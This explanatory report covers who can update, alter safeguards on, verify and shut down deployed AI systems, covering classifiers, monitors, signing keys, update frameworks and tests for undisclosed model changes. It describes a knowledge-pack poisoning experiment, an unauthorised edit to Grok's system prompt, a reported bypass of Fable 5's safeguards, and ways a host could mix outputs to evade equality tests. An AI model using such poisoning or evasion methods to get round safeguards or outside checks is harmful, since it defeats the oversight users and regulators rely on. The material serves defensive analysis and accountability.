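# Who Controls Updates, Safeguards and Shutdown in Deployed AI Systems, and How Outsiders Can Check

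## What can be changed in an AI system after release

An AI system such as a chatbot or coding assistant consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training and which turn input text into output text. The surrounding software determines who may use the model, what instructions it receives in addition to the user's words, which requests and answers are allowed through, and what the model can do besides write. Developers usually test a system before release, and many publish the results, but they keep changing the system afterward. Depending on where it runs, a cloud company, a customer or anyone with a copy can change it too. Regulators and others who rely on the published results therefore have reason to ask who can change the system and whether outsiders can check those changes.

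### One request through a hosted system

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company and is accessed over a network. Suppose an analyst at a software company asks such a model to look for security flaws in a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. Her request passes through about eight stages, though their order varies between products and some checks run more than once.

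At the access check, the developer's servers look up what the account may use. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for programmers, says that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer's software attaches a separate identifier to each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose the model, so one person's conduct can lock out their colleagues. OpenAI sets the thresholds, and the customer controls only the identifiers and who gets a login.

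Routing then picks the model that will answer. The name in a request may refer to a snapshot, meaning one fixed version, or an alias, which the developer can point at a newer snapshot at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of nine developers and seven hosting companies, found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Routers can also choose a model based on a message's content. OpenAI (2025) describes one that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a different model, and the head of ChatGPT said that it works message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that, at a lower level of the system, the operator can redirect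 traffic to another version by editing a configuration file.

The software next puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the analyst's words. The company that builds the product writes this prompt, and even a line or two can affect how well the product works. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line instructing Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20. Users had already complained that the assistant had got worse after two other product changes that spring, which were a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning. None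 of these changes affected customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

An input filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts requests into permitted and blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that the classifiers on its Opus 5 model check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the analyst's attachment could trigger one even if her typed question would not. Opus 5 may pass some requests, including those to search compiled programs for vulnerabilities, to an older, less capable model and notify the user. The analyst can turn off this automatic switch, so that the conversation pauses instead, but she cannot turn off the classifier. Her employer can apply to a verification programme for looser cyber restrictions.

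The developer can replace a model's weights with retrained ones. Whoever runs the servers can also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Together AI, ran the openly published model gpt-oss-120b in a stated low-precision format, while another, Groq, did not disclose the precision it used.

To take an action such as running a suspect program in a test environment, the model writes a structured request that separate software carries out. The customer often has the most control over this step. OpenAI tells customers who build such workflows to compare each proposed action with an approved scope, hold ambiguous ones for a person to review, and refuse everything when no reviewer is available. OpenAI's approval of a customer for advanced cyber work does not set up any of these checks.

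An output filter checks the draft answer. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for the classifier that screens biology requests and outputs on another of its models, Fable 5, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that handovers of biology questions to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 began to answer many questions it had not answered before because the classifier, a smaller model that runs beside it, had changed. On Microsoft's cloud, customers can adjust the filters on inputs and outputs, but only customers Microsoft has approved can switch them off.

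The last stage, a monitor, tracks the model's behaviour throughout a task. OpenAI attached one to every use of tools by outside users of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that classifiers read the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task ends.

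### The update layer and the control layer

The update layer is the machinery for replacing a deployed system's weights, code or settings. The control layer consists of the parts that govern the model from outside its weights: the system prompt, filters, monitors, access rules and shutdown mechanism. Safeguards are the instructions, filters and monitors in the control layer that restrict what the model does.

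Two products that Anthropic released on June 9, 2026 show how much the control layer can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Testing the underlying model without safeguards would have revealed little about what a Fable 5 user could get from it.

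The update and control layers overlap when someone replaces part of the control layer. For example, Anthropic needed the update layer to install the retrained biology classifier, which is part of the control layer. A person with access to the update layer can therefore weaken a system's safeguards without changing its weights. Installing new weights behind old filters involves only the update layer. When OpenAI suspends an account, it uses the control layer without replacing any part of it.

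Refusals can depend on both the model's weights and settings outside them. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden cyber requests, and on the company's own set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions) Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing that trained behaviour requires new weights. But OpenAI also trained in an adjustable boundary, and it applies a stricter one to accounts it rates as higher-risk. That setting is chosen outside the weights, so an auditor with a perfect copy of them still could not tell which boundary applies to a particular customer.

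Abraham and Bucknall use slightly different categories, separating changes to the model, to the system around it and to the surface through which people use it. They observe that current governance obligations apply mainly to the model. Those obligations would cover one of the eight stages on the analyst's path.

### Hashes, signatures and signing keys

Whoever installs an update needs to know that the file is the one the developer approved. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A signing key is a secret number that its holder uses to add a digital signature to the file, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

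Suppose a settings file contains one word, DENY, the rule a filter applies to some class of request. A toy hash of the file adds up the letters' places in the alphabet (4 + 5 + 14 + 25 = 48) and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 15. To sign the file, the developer raises the hash to the power of a secret key, here 7, and divides $15^7$ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 27. The developer sends the file with 27 as its signature. The recipient, who knows the public key, 3, and the number 33, divides $27^3$ by 33 and gets a remainder of 15. This matches the hash of the file, so the file passes. If someone changes the word to ALLOW on the way, the hash becomes 30 but the signature still gives 15, so the check fails.

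In the toy example, anyone could work out the secret number 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and any rearrangement of the letters in DENY has the same hash. Real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash functions for which nobody knows how to produce two files with the same hash.

A valid signature shows that a holder of the key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the approval was wise or that the file was produced honestly. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that this fails for trained models, because two runs of the same training on the same machines produce different weights. An intruder in the training cluster could plant a hidden fault, and the resulting model would still have a valid signature. Signatures also help only if people use them. Hugging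 Face, a site where developers share models, let uploaders sign them, but Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* that few did, probably because managing keys is laborious and slows the upload.

Users of a hosted model never receive the file, so they can't hash it. One host, Replicate, labels each version with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall regard as the strongest link of its kind in their sample. I think it is still only partial, because users must trust that Replicate's servers run the file identified by the label. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded, is meant to address that gap.

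### Four forms of deployment

Hosting is one of several ways to deploy a model. A customer-held model is a closed model that runs on infrastructure the customer controls, such as a bank's own data centre. Other models run on a user's phone or laptop, or in their car. Open weights are weights that the developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. Where a copy runs largely determines what each party can do to it, though contracts and built-in mechanisms can change this.

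| Form | Who can update | Who can alter safeguards | Who can shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Developer or host, without the user's help | Developer or host; customers within the options offered | Developer or host for everyone; customers only for their own use |
| Customer-held | Vendor supplies updates; customer installs them, unless the vendor has kept remote access | Customer, for whatever runs outside the weights and is open to editing; vendor through new releases | Customer; vendor only through a mechanism it has built in |
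| On a user's device | Usually the device maker or app developer; the owner may be able to refuse | Maker or developer through updates; owner if the device accepts modified software | Owner, by deletion or switching off; maker if it has kept a remote switch |
| Open weights | Each operator, for its own copy | Each operator | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |

"Developer or host" in the top row can hide a division of power between the two. Microsoft by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that Abraham and Bucknall did not find in OpenAI's own service. They also record that Anthropic withdrew its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until September 10, so the model remained available for 143 days after its developer retired it.

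Copies of the same model can be deployed in different forms. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are open, and a company that downloads them controls everything in the bottom row. If a company instead uses the model through Together AI, the system is hosted, and Together AI can change the precision, filters or version.

### Verifying, modifying and disabling

An outsider, meaning anyone who does not operate the system, might have the power to verify what is running, modify it, or disable it, but having one of these powers does not guarantee the others.

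In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, read its public system prompt and found a new instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They complained, and Fortune (2025) quotes an xAI engineer saying that the company reverted it immediately. The users could check this component but not edit it, and if xAI had ignored the complaints, they could only have kept complaining. By contrast, a Microsoft customer with approval to switch off content filters can change a safeguard, but cannot check from Microsoft's disclosures the precision at which it runs a model's weights, because Microsoft is one of the six hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that do not disclose this.

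The clearest case of a power to disable a released model came on June 12, 2026, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access only by foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order did not let the government change the code or inspect the servers. Officials tested the old and new safeguards through separate cooperation with the company. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier and the government had lifted the controls.

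In that case, the government had legal authority, but Anthropic kept the technical ability. Someone can also have the technical ability without the authority. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it gave a set response on a political topic. The bot ran the new prompt even though the change was unauthorised, according to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced.

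Terms of service can also limit outside verification. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in terms that could cover it. Researchers with the technical access to benchmark a model could therefore lose their accounts for doing so.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that it is unclear whether the vendor or a company's own head of IT has the authority to shut down a model embedded in the company's business software.

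## Signing keys and who can authorise an update

### A signed update from build to revocation

When a developer sends an update to a machine someone else operates, such as a bank's server or a phone, software on that machine usually accepts the update only if it has a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key therefore has much of the update authority, the practical power to change a running system, though the machine's owner may still decide when to install the update.

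Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, built an AI assistant that runs without a network connection on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. It answers questions by looking up passages in a stored collection, called a knowledge pack. The publisher updates the assistant's knowledge by sending a new pack, without changing the model's weights.

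To build a pack, the publisher gathers the passages and converts each into a list of numbers that the assistant uses for searching. Converting 950 passages took the Raspberry Pi about 29 minutes, so the researchers propose that publishers do this step elsewhere. A program then hashes each file in the pack and writes the hashes into a list called the manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, so one signature covers every file. The pack can travel by any route, including a memory stick, because a change to any file would alter its hash. When the pack arrives, the device checks the signature with a public key it already stores, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest, which takes about 4.5 milliseconds. If everything matches, the device loads the pack. If someone steals the signing key, perhaps much later, the publisher has to revoke it by telling devices to stop trusting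 it.

The signature and hash checks stopped only three of the nine bad packs tested. The device rejected a pack signed with an unknown key, one with an altered passage and one whose search index came from a different build. It accepted an older pack, a reissue of the current one, an expired one, one built for a different search model and two signed with a key that the publisher had revoked. An attacker could use an older pack to bring back a mistake that the publisher had already fixed, without forging anything.

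The researchers then added more information to the manifest: a version number that must rise with each pack, an expiry date, the required search model and the name of the signing key. With these checks, the device refused all nine bad packs, and verification took only 0.02 milliseconds longer.

But their first version of the stricter program had a flaw. It tried the signature against every key in the device's store, including the revoked one, and then separately checked whether the publisher had revoked the key named in the manifest. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest and pass both checks. The researchers found the error in review and fixed it by checking the signature only against the key named in the manifest. They did not test everything the corrected program depends on, such as whether an attacker could reset the device's record of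 the last version number. The expiry check also needs an accurate clock.

### Dividing the authority among several keys

No check on the device helps much if an attacker gets hold of the current key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two close calls from 2008. An intruder broke into the server that Fedora, a version of Linux, used for signing its software. Staff typed the key's passphrase on that server, so the intruder might have captured both the key and the passphrase. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which gave no protection if the intruder could also use the old key. At Red Hat, another Linux distributor, an intruder signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the key had never left its special hardware, but the intruder could get files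 signed without taking the key, and the paper treats the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having it.

The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to limit the damage from stolen keys by dividing signing among four roles, each with its own keys. TUF's *Roles and metadata* gives the current definitions of these roles, and Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief could do with enough keys to sign for each one.

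| Role | What its keyholders sign | What a thief could do with this role |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Anything, by naming the thief's own keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the update files | Nothing, without the snapshot and timestamp roles as well |
| Snapshot | The current versions of the targets lists | Nothing alone; with the timestamp role, combine files from different dates |
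| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot file, re-signed often | Hide new updates until other signed files expire |

In the original design, a device starts with the timestamp file, which is small and changes often. If that file points to a new snapshot, the device downloads the snapshot to see whether the root or targets file has changed. If the root file has changed, the device starts again with the new keys. The targets file gives the hash that the update must match. At each step the device counts the valid signatures, checks the expiry date and refuses any file older than the last one it accepted.

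Each role can also require signatures from *t* of its *n* keys, so that an attacker with only *t* − 1 of them cannot sign anything that devices will accept. Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles, even if each has only two keys, and consider a single key enough for the other roles. If a publisher follows this advice, a thief who steals any one key can at worst hide new updates for a while. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends that timestamp and snapshot files expire after one day and root and targets files after a year. A device with an accurate clock should therefore notice within about a day that something is wrong.

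In practice the roles may be less separate than they look. Publishers often keep the snapshot and timestamp keys on a connected server so that it can sign automatically. An intruder who takes over that server gets both, and then needs only the targets keys to send out malicious updates. Samuel and colleagues also warn that a small organisation with many keys will probably store several of them together, so that they protect no better than one.

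To revoke a stolen targets key, the root keyholders sign a new list of trusted keys without it, and devices stop trusting the key once they receive the list. This doesn't work if the thief has enough root keys to sign their own list. The publisher must then get a new root file to every device through another trusted channel, which could mean reinstalling the software by hand.

### Signing a model

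The same methods work for any file, including model weights, but developers have to take the extra step of signing them. In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a model signing library, developed with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library signs a whole folder at once and can handle files much larger than those of ordinary software.

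Google recommends using it with Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from looking after a long-lived key. The developer, or an automated job, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore ties a temporary signing key to that identity and records the signature in a public log. The key expires soon afterwards, so a thief who finds it later can't use it. Someone who takes over the developer's login could still sign new files, so the developer has to protect that account instead.

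Chaudhuri and colleagues mention an attack that this kind of signature could expose. As a demonstration, someone altered a popular model to spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a name that looked legitimate. The uploader could have signed the altered model, but only under their own identity, so a user who knew whose signature to expect would have noticed. The library can also sign the intermediate copies that developers save during training, so that nobody can swap in a corrupted one after an interruption. Google left that option off by default because signing such large files can slow training.

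It is hard to tell how many developers sign their models. Google's announcement mentions plans to build signing into model-sharing sites and training software, but names no site that requires signatures. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that Google was starting to sign records of how it trained its own models, so that an insider could not overwrite one undetected. Neither source gives the number of signed models in circulation or any evidence that people who download them check the signatures.

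### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature on a model, as on any file, shows where the model came from and that it is intact, but not that it is safe. Google's claim that users can trust a signed model assumes that nobody compromised the systems used to train it.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested what happens when the signature is genuine but the content is bad. They took 30 questions that the assistant had answered correctly and, for each, wrote five passages asserting a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack and signed it with the publisher's current key. The stricter verifier accepted the pack because it was new, compatible and properly signed. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The assistant gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Further checks on whether the stored passages supported the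 assistant's answers caught only one of the 14 planted answers, because the planted passages did support them.

The researchers had made the attack fairly easy. They added about one poisoned passage for every six genuine ones, and a careful editor might have spotted the repetitive wording. They poisoned documents, not weights. The problem is probably worse for weights, because nobody can read a hidden behaviour directly from billions of numbers the way an editor can read 150 suspicious passages.

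Retraining the model and comparing hashes would not expose such a behaviour, because no two training runs give the same weights and the hashes would differ even without tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the differences partly to how computers round when they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The processors used for training keep more digits, but they do many calculations at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. The tiny differences feed into the next step of training and grow over millions of steps. Changes to drivers and other supporting software can also alter the results.

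Most outsiders could not even carry out a second training run. They would need the training data, a great deal of computing power and a full record of what the developer did. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training often consists of improvised steps that nobody records in one place. Engineers may also add new data or code during a run.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose reducing what outsiders have to take on trust. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantizing the weights can give identical results from identical inputs, so someone with the inputs could repeat those steps and compare hashes. This would help outsiders check whether a host had derived its compressed model from the published weights, if the host disclosed its method. Only the training run would then depend on a signed account of what happened. They also discuss checking whether a second run falls within an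 expected statistical range, and using secure hardware to certify the run, but neither method yet exists for the largest models.

The signed account could be an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, base model, settings and software that went into a model. Two standard formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption remains limited. A list written by the developer is also only as reliable as the developer, so the paper's prototype moves training to a neutral platform. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings but cannot run any other code there. The platform runs the training, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting list.

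In the researchers' tests, the prototype reliably detected unauthorised changes to these files and added very little delay. However, it handles only fairly simple models that sort data into categories or predict numbers. To use it, a leading AI company would have to hand its most valuable data and code to someone else, and everyone would have to trust whoever ran the platform.

### Permission to change a hosted model

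With a hosted model, anyone with the right internal permission can change what the developer's servers run, so that permission serves the same purpose as a signing key. An intruder or employee who has it is in the same position as the intruder at Red Hat, who could use the company's signing system without taking its key. TUF does not address this problem because Samuel and colleagues assumed that a publisher's internal processes were secure and left them out of the design.

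In May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the Grok bot's prompt. xAI said the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but outsiders can't tell from the published file whether the bot is running the same text.

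Google has described a stricter system, Binary Authorization for Borg, named after the software that manages the company's servers. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it prevents any one person from making an unapproved change to the code in use. Several people must review and approve each change, and an approved build system must produce the program from that code. The settings of jobs on the servers have similar protection. Google introduced the system to guard against malicious employees and outsiders who take over an employee's computer.

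Both companies required review, but Google built the requirement into the system that decides which programs may run. By xAI's own account, someone could bypass its review. Google's approach would help against an edit like the one to Grok only if it covered prompts. A rule requiring two people to approve new code won't stop engineers from changing a prompt if they can do so on a settings page where changes take effect immediately.

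Google's own description of its system dates from 2024, and outsiders cannot test the rule by trying to break it. The people who approve changes also work for Google. They can stop a colleague from acting against the company's wishes, but their role is not to block changes that management wants.

### Giving outsiders some of the keys

Outsiders would need to hold some of the keys to restrain the developer as well. Suppose five keys can approve updates to a model that runs on customers' servers. The developer holds three, and a government safety institute and an independent auditor hold one each. If the quorum, the minimum number of keys needed to approve an update, is four, the developer needs at least one outsider's approval. The Update Framework already supports such rules, so this would not require new cryptography.

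With a quorum of three, the developer can authorise an update using only its own three keys, but with a quorum of four it also needs at least one outsider's signature. In general, if the quorum is *q* and the developer holds *d* keys, it needs *q* − *d* outside signatures, or none if *d* is at least *q*. With a quorum of four, the two outsiders can block an update together, but neither can block it alone because the other can still sign. They also cannot release an update without two of the developer's keyholders. With a quorum of three they would need only one, so a single disloyal employee could join them and release an update against the company's wishes.

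Losing a key changes who can block an update. If the auditor loses its key, all four remaining keyholders must sign, so the safety institute or any one of the developer's keyholders can block an update alone. If both outsiders lose their keys, the developer cannot update the model at all until someone replaces the keys. In TUF, the root keyholders replace keys, so a developer that controlled the root role alone could replace the outsiders' keys with its own or lower the quorum to three. To prevent this, changes to the keys or the quorum must also require an outside signature.

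Collusion may be a bigger risk than theft. The developer has to win over only one of the two outsiders, and if it pays the auditor's fees, it already has some influence. Requiring all five signatures would mean both outsiders had to agree, but then one refusal or lost key would stop every update. An outsider might also sign without looking closely. Nobody can rebuild the model to confirm that it was trained honestly, so the value of an outside signature depends entirely on the tests behind it.

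Tests take time, which is a problem when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. If each of the two outsiders can respond within an hour in 90% of emergencies, and their absences are unrelated, at least one will respond in time in 99% of emergencies, but both will in only 81%. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer's three keys alone could approve an emergency patch that expires after three days unless an outsider also signs it. Customers' servers would have to refuse a second emergency patch in a row, because otherwise the developer could renew the exception indefinitely.

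TUF also lets a publisher give different groups of keyholders authority over different files. The developer might need an outside signature for new weights or a new system prompt but not for a list of suspended accounts. It could then suspend an abusive user immediately without being able to replace the model on its own.

A quorum can restrain the developer only if the developer does not control the machine that counts the signatures. This is possible on a customer's server, but on its own servers the developer could switch the check off. In any case, neither xAI's promised checks nor Google's approval system gives an outsider a signing key.

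### Witnesses to an update

Some outsiders may not want to be responsible for approving updates, and a developer may refuse to give them a veto. Witness co-signing requires less of both, because a witness can sign just to confirm that it has seen the update, without judging whether the update is a good idea. In CoSi, a protocol for collective signing, independent servers sign the same statement and combine their signatures into one that a device can check quickly.

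*CHAINIAC*, by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, applies this idea to software updates. A device accepts a release only if enough witnesses have co-signed it, and the release goes into a public transparency log. Suppose a developer wants to send a weakened version to one customer, perhaps under a court order like the one the FBI obtained against Apple in 2016. The customer's device would reject the update unless enough witnesses co-signed it. If they did, the developer could still send it but would have trouble keeping it secret, because the log would contain the hash of a version that no other customer had received.

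Witnesses that only have to record a hash can sign automatically within seconds, which barely delays an urgent patch. CHAINIAC also has independent parties check that a program matches its source code, but that check would not work for trained weights, because even an honest second training run produces different weights. Witnesses to a model update could establish when the developer released new weights, but not whether the new model was more willing to help with a cyberattack. They would not see a change to a prompt on the developer's own servers unless the developer chose to send them the new text.

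## Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

If a developer changes a hosted model without telling witnesses, outsiders can look for the change by reading what the developer publishes or by questioning the model repeatedly and comparing its answers.

### What counts as a silent update

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change, made without public disclosure, that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves toward users. Under their stricter scoring rules, a disclosure counts only if it links the change to a named version and an effective date. A blog post that announced better safety filters but gave no version or date would count as disclosure under the general definition but not under the scoring rules.

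Of the hard cases, a changed filter is the easiest to classify. If Anthropic had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier without telling anyone, that would have been a silent update, because users would have received different answers even though the model's weights were the same. Abraham and Bucknall explicitly count undisclosed changes to classifiers and routing as silent updates.

Lower numerical precision is a harder case, because its effect on behaviour may be too small to count as material. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several open models with their 8-bit versions. The larger of two Llama 3 models scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. The smaller model's score on a set of maths problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, though the researchers ran that test only four times. The same reduction in precision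 could therefore be material for one model but not another, and a host would have to test each model to find out.

When a developer points a product name at a new snapshot, the update is silent only if the developer does not disclose it. DeepSeek repeatedly replaced the model behind deepseek-chat but recorded the releases in a public changelog, so these updates were not silent under the general definition, even though a customer who never read the changelog would have had no warning.

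The definition sets no minimum size for a material change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest numerical thresholds that would trigger disclosure or re-evaluation, but only as illustrations.

### What developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure disclosure. It scores nine developers on 29 questions, on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Four further questions apply to the seven hosting companies. Most questions are yes-or-no and worth one point or none, and a developer can score at most 37.

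After the researchers had fixed the questions and rules, one person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would have disagreed. The researchers published the evidence for each score, more than 270 entries in all, and searched for counterexamples when no developer met a criterion.

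The developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was partly closed to new users during the study. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The individual answers are more useful than these totals, because a developer can earn points for clear retirement notices without giving outsiders any way to check what it is running.

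| What the developer publishes or allows | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Instructions for requesting one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Benchmarking by outsiders, under its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
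| The exact snapshot used in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9, partially |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine developers (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of an existing version. None of the seven developers that run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot it is using at a given time. A regulator who tests the chatbot therefore can't assume that the results apply to a business using the API.

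The scorecard measures what outsiders can see, so a developer may keep careful internal records of every change and still score zero on a question about disclosure.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

A chain of custody would let outsiders trace the system customers use back to the system that was evaluated. This chain can break even when a developer publishes a lot. OpenAI's forty-page report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for systems labeled gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while OpenAI's API offered dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wants to repeat the tests doesn't know which one to request.

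Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. But for some dangerous capabilities, it reported the highest score among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Those scores may be useful as a worst case, but they do not describe the model customers receive.

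Even a precise version name would not prove which system produced a response. The developer's server adds the name to the API response as text, and could send the same name while running other weights, a new system prompt or a weaker filter. Replicate's content hashes also require trust in the host, but an evaluator could print the hash in its report, and later users could request the same version. Replicate shows that a commercial service can keep fixed, findable versions, so other hosts' practices seem to be a matter of choice.

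Contracts can also make independent checks risky. Six developers have terms that restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's mention it explicitly, forbidding use of its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI rely on broader clauses about competing products.

In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause, its rule against competing uses, to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI was a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a regulator. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for auditors and academics who benchmark in good faith. To qualify, they might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer.

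### Comparing a model's answers

A model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so one unexpected answer is weak evidence of a change. An auditor needs enough answers to tell a change from random variation.

Suppose a model refused a borderline request 70% of the time in March, and the auditor wants to know whether the rate has fallen to 60% by June. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall of this size (the power). The number of answers she needs from each month is

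$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{2\times0.65\times0.35}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4}}{0.7-0.6}\right)^2\approx 356$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and the square roots reflect how much the counts vary by chance. She needs about 356 answers from March and 356 from June. If the rate had fallen only to 65%, she would need nearly 1,400 from each month. She needs to have collected the March answers in March, because the old system may no longer be available.

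This comparison considers only whether the model refused each prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the full text of the answers. The researchers send the same prompts to a hosted model and to a reference copy. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). If answers from the same source match each other more closely than answers from different sources, the two systems probably differ. To measure how large a gap chance alone can produce, the researchers repeatedly draw both sets of answers from the reference copy.

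In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against lower-precision and watermarked models, at a 5% significance level. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect retraining on a subject unrelated to the test prompts. After the researchers trained a model on computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

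In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies. They lowered the significance level to 1% and flagged a version only if it differed from the published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Each test cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 of the 31 versions. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while those from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every one. The paper discloses Liang's role and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

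Some of the 11 flagged versions may have used the right weights on different software. When Cai and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness and sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to differences in serving software and to small variations in how graphics chips calculate.

Cai and colleagues also got much weaker results from the same test. On smaller models it detected fewer than one in five switches to lower precision, and it is unclear why the earlier simulations differed so much. It worked better on larger models, but a host could defeat it by mixing answers from the original and lower-precision models. When 20% of the answers came from the lower-precision model, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an unchanged model.

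Simpler checks did no better at detecting lower precision. Text classifiers trained to tell the original models from their compressed versions were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family and developer, and a host could often change the answer with one line in the system prompt.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

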